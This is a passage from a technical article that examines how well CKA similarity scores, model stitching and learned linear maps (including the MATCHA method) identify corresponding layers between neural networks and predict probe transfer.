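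In the earlier four-prompt example, layer X has only the topic feature, and layer Y also has a feature of strength $c$ that separates questions from statements.

| Strength *c* | CKA | Variance of X predictable from Y | Variance of Y predictable from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 100% | 20% |

CKA is the same in both directions, but a map can work better in one direction than the other. Y always predicts X perfectly, even when CKA is 0.24. In the first row, CKA is 0.97, yet a probe that detects questions in layer Y would be useless on activations mapped from X, because X doesn't encode whether the text is a question.

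CKA can be low even when perfect maps exist in both directions. Suppose one layer holds ten copies of the topic feature and one copy of the question feature, while another holds one copy of the topic feature and ten of the question feature. Either layer predicts the other exactly, but their CKA is 0.20. With a hundred copies instead of ten, it is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can compute the same function while their CKA tends to zero, and that duplicated features are enough to cause this.

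Irrelevant noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong noise in extra directions to one of two otherwise identical representations. CKA falls to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the original representation and $P$ is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.1. A linear map could still recover the original representation from the noisy one by dropping the extra directions.

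A high CKA is more informative about maps than a low one. *Contravariance Theory* also shows that a high linear CKA implies a good fit by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A good fit means that the map recovers most of the variance, but the feature a probe needs may be in the rest.

A map also needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit it, because in wide layers regression, like CCA, can usually fit even random numbers perfectly.

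### Changing the score without changing the function

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed that CKA can change greatly while a network's behaviour stays almost the same. In one of their manipulations, described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they took two identical representations and moved a single example in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as separable.

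The formula for CKA explains why. If example $i$ moves far enough, the moved layer has only one important pattern, which contrasts that example with all the others. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{K_{ii}}{\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

where $K$ is the centred Gram matrix before the move. If all the centred vectors originally had the same length, this equals $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)}/(n-1)$. With 1,000 examples and a participation ratio of 20, the limit is 0.0045, exactly the random-pairing baseline for this layer and one with a single dominant direction. The other 999 examples have not moved at all. If the moved example left along a direction that the others don't use, a linear map can discard that direction and recover the original layer.

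In the other manipulation, Davari and colleagues modified several layers to give them CKA scores chosen in advance, again with little effect on the network's function. Because these changes were deliberate, they do not show how often ordinary training produces misleading scores. But the massive activations and dominant images described earlier can distort CKA in much the same way without deliberate changes.

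Evidence from less artificial changes is mixed. In one comparison the survey describes, CKA tracked changes in behaviour less closely than orthogonal Procrustes, which measures the distance between two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. In a second comparison, which deleted neurons from image networks, both measures tracked behaviour better than CCA did. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with their values from before training or with new random ones. CKA distinguished the two cases, but it predicted the resulting test accuracy less well than two other measures that also use data.

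### Joining two models at a layer

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's activations. It runs the first layers of model A, passes their output through a connecting layer, and continues with the later layers of model B. The combined model's loss shows how much useful information reaches B's later layers. A direction in activation space affects this loss if those layers depend on it, even if its variance is small.

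Brown and colleagues applied stitching to small language models of three and four layers, training only the linear layer that connected them. The models differed in their activation function, the nonlinear step inside the feed-forward part. Some used GeLU, a standard choice, and others used SoLU, which is meant to make individual neurons easier to interpret. At every layer, passing GeLU activations into a SoLU model raised the loss less than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that GeLU models may represent more of the information needed to predict text.

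A single CKA score is symmetric, so it cannot show this difference. A high stitching loss might only mean that the connecting layer was hard to train, so the researchers also stitched identical models together. Both mixed combinations did worse than GeLU stitched to GeLU, so training difficulty alone could not explain the results.

In a second experiment, CKA and stitching agreed. The models were copies of BERT fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but some failed on sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on words the two sentences share. Brown and colleagues compared the ten copies that scored best on this harder test and the ten that scored worst. They stitched models together without a connecting layer, which was reasonable because all the copies came from one pretrained model and so already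 shared coordinates.

Joining a good copy to a bad one barely reduced accuracy in the early layers but reduced it considerably in the last quarter of the network. Joining two copies from the same group reduced accuracy little at any layer. CKA also separated the groups only in the late layers, even though the inputs were ordinary sentences on which both groups did well. CKA can therefore locate a difference that matters for behaviour. But the experiment compared each layer only with the same layer of another copy, so it did not test whether CKA can identify the right match among all the layers.

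### Linear maps between a shallow and a deep model

Csordás and colleagues did test every pair of layers, using linear maps instead of CKA. They wanted to know whether a deeper model performs computations that a shallower one lacks. If it does, some of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the shallower model. They chose Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, which have 28 and 48 layers and split text into the same tokens. For each pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f$ from the small model's activations to the large model's and measured the relative error:

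$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{14B}}-f(h^{\text{1.5B}})\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{14B}}\rVert}$$

The errors formed a clear diagonal. Predictions were best between layers at nearly the same relative depth, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

The diagonal is good evidence that the two models build up linearly predictable information in the same order. The conclusion about computation is less certain, because the relative error gives most weight to large components of the predicted layer. If a nearly constant component makes up 99% of a vector's squared length, a map that predicts only this component has a relative error of just 0.1. Anything new that the larger model computes could be in the remaining 1%. The result also comes from a single pair of models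 in one family. CKA heatmaps within a family can show a similar diagonal, as they did for the Llama-2 chat models, so similarity and mappability give much the same matches here.

### Learning which layers to combine

Sudakov and colleagues compare CKA with a learned map across different families of models. Their method, MATCHA, predicts the activations at every layer of a target model from those at every layer of a source model. It jointly learns which source layers to use for each target layer and how to convert the source model's coordinates into the target's.

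Let $X^s$ hold the source model's last-token activations for one prompt, with one row per layer. The layer map $\alpha$ is a table with one row per target layer and one column per source layer, and each row contains positive weights that add up to 1. The method first mixes the source layers and then converts the features:

$$Z=\alpha(X^s)\,X^s\,W,\qquad \hat X^t=Z+\mathrm{FF}(Z)$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix and FF is a small feed-forward network. To compute $\alpha$, MATCHA learns a query vector for each target layer, derives a key vector from each source layer's activations, and turns the products of queries and keys into weights. The keys depend on the prompt, so the layer map can vary with the prompt. But all layers share $W$ and FF, so the predictions for two target layers can differ only if their rows of $\alpha$ differ.

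The researchers tested seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 16 to 36 layers and widths from 1,536 to 4,096. They used each model as both source and target with every other model, which gives 42 ordered pairs. They trained the maps on prompts from LIMA, a small and varied set of instructions, and tested them on 300 other prompts.

Their main measure, recall at 1, is the share of test prompts for which the target model's true activation is the one nearest to the predicted activation. Guessing would succeed 1 time in 300. They also trained a hallucination probe on the target model to predict whether an answer to a trivia question is correct, then applied it to activations mapped from the source model. Its score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

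Two of the alternatives keep MATCHA's shared feature map but fix the layer map in advance. One pairs each target layer with the single source layer at the same relative depth. The other computes CKA between every source and target layer and converts each target layer's scores into weights.

| Model pairs | Measure | Learned map | Relative depth | CKA weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth | Recall at 1 | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.544 |
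| Equal depth | Probe AUC | 0.683 | 0.646 | 0.549 |
| Deeper to shallower | Recall at 1 | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.634 |
| Deeper to shallower | Probe AUC | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.593 |
| Shallower to deeper | Recall at 1 | 0.808 | 0.686 | 0.567 |
| Shallower to deeper | Probe AUC | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.597 |

Sudakov and colleagues describe the first group as models of comparable size, but they have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Because all of them have 28 layers, another baseline, which aligns layers by counting back from the output, uses exactly the same layer pairs as relative depth. The two scored 0.716 and 0.727, so training alone can produce differences of about 0.01 in recall. The CKA weights fall short by far more than that, but the learned map's advantage in probe transfer from deeper to shallower models is too small to count as a real difference.

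These scores depend on the feature map as well as the choice of layers. An earlier method, Command-V, also pairs layers by relative depth but fits a separate linear regression for each pair. Its recall for models of equal depth was 0.541, compared with 0.727 for the shared feature map. Changing only the feature map made as much difference as replacing relative depth with CKA weights.

Success on one measure also doesn't guarantee success on another. A method based on optimal transport, which matches two sets of features with as little total mismatch as possible, had a recall of 0.030 for these pairs. Yet its transferred probe scored 0.642, almost the same as with relative depth. A map can lose the details that identify individual prompts and still preserve the direction that a probe uses.

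### Did the comparison test CKA's best matches?

The poor results for CKA seem to show that its matches are bad guides to transfer. But the baseline did not use the best-matching layer. It used a softmax, which gives source layer $j$ the weight

$$w_j=\frac{e^{S_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}/T}}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is its CKA with target layer $i$, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. CKA values lie between 0 and 1, so at $T=1$ no layer can have more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of any other. Even if one of 28 source layers had a CKA of 1 and all the others had 0, the perfect match would receive only 9% of the weight.

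For a more typical row, suppose the best of 28 layers scores 0.9 and all the others score 0.5.

| Temperature | Weight of the best layer | Weight of each other layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.03% |

In an appendix, Sudakov and colleagues list the settings they tried for each method. For the CKA baseline, they list only the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data, and no temperature. For the learned map, they list four temperatures, and its scores can also grow without limit during training. If the CKA baseline used the usual temperature of 1, every target layer received nearly the plain average of all source layers, so the shared feature map had almost no way to produce different predictions for different target layers.

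The CKA baseline did poorly even between closely related models, which fits this explanation. From Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, its validation error was 0.259, compared with 0.147 for relative depth. If CKA's best matches follow the diagonal within this family, using those matches alone should have given an error much closer to 0.147.

The other detail comes from a test in which the researchers chose the target layer whose probe worked best on the mapped activations. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target and each of the other six models as the source, the chosen layers were all between 16 and 19 with the learned map, but were 1, 4, 5, 5, 16 and 20 with CKA weights. This scatter would be expected if all target layers received nearly the same mix. However, it is only weak support, because a variant of MATCHA with fixed keys also produced scattered choices.

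The comparison therefore shows that softly averaging over layers by CKA works badly, but it doesn't test the single best match. One could test that by lowering the temperature, using only the layer with the highest score, or averaging the positions of the few best layers as in the centroid rule. The best match might still do badly for other reasons. In the heatmap of two Qwen3 models described earlier, layers 1 to 15 of the smaller model all had the same best match in the larger one, so under a shared feature map they would again receive identical predictions.

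### How to read a learned layer map

Averaged over prompts, MATCHA's layer maps put much of their weight on source layers at about the same relative depth as the target layer, and deeper target layers generally draw on deeper source layers. Each target layer uses a band of source layers instead of a single one. When the two models differ in depth, the band bends away from the line of equal relative depth in the middle of the network. The pattern is less clear in maps that involve Gemma, and predictions for those model pairs are also less accurate.

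Sudakov and colleagues infer that the correspondence between layers is many-to-many because retrieval became much worse when they kept only the source layer with the largest weight for each target layer. Keeping the top few layers helped, but the full map was always best. However, they made these cuts in a map trained to use many layers, without adapting the rest of the method. A map trained with a single source layer from the start might do better.

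Even a real advantage for a band of layers would have more than one possible explanation. Neighbouring layers of the source model contain much of the same information, so different weights can produce nearly the same mix. Averaging several layers can also reduce noise, even if each layer has no separate counterpart in the target. Because the weights are never negative, the map cannot subtract one source layer from the next to isolate what a block added. The width of the band therefore depends on this kind of map as well as on the two models.

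The evidence that layer correspondence depends on the prompt is also mixed. Two variants that learned one fixed layer map for all prompts did worse than MATCHA, so the researchers suggested that the correspondence may change with the input. But both variants almost always worked best at the lowest temperature tested, so an even lower temperature, which would sharpen the weights further, might have improved them.

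A third variant averaged MATCHA's layer maps over a set of validation prompts and used that fixed average for every prompt. This should have done clearly worse than the full method if the correspondence changed much from prompt to prompt. The fixed average had the lowest error for 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the full method. However, the full method had the best recall for 25 pairs, and the fixed average for only 10. The fixed average also failed badly for some pairs. For the mapping from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B, the share of true activations whose nearest prediction belonged to the same prompt was 0.255 with the fixed average and 0.928 with the full method. So for many pairs one layer map works for nearly all prompts, but a few pairs seem to need a map that adapts to the prompt.

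### Does a description have to predict transfer?

One reply to these results is that CKA was never meant to predict whether a map will work. Kornblith and colleagues designed it to compare the geometry of layers and deliberately rejected measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps. Two layers can arrange the prompts similarly even if no useful probe transfers between them. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) also interprets CKA this way, taking a high score between two layers to show that they preserve a similar geometry, but not that one simply copies the other.

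In tests where the corresponding layer was known, CKA found it about twice as often as linear regression did, both in the image networks and in the residual stream of the translation models. Regression probably does worse because several layers contain enough information to predict the same target, so their scores are close. A layer can therefore map well onto another without being its counterpart.

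The reply does not help someone who uses a heatmap to decide where to apply a probe. They are assuming that high CKA predicts good transfer, which needs its own test. For each target layer, one could fit separate maps from the source layer with the highest CKA, the layer at equal relative depth, and a few randomly chosen layers. The maps should all have the same form and be fitted on the same prompts, then compared by how well the probe works with each of them on new prompts. If the layer with the highest CKA did no better than the one at equal relative depth, the heatmap would not have improved the choice, even if it described the two models' geometry accurately.
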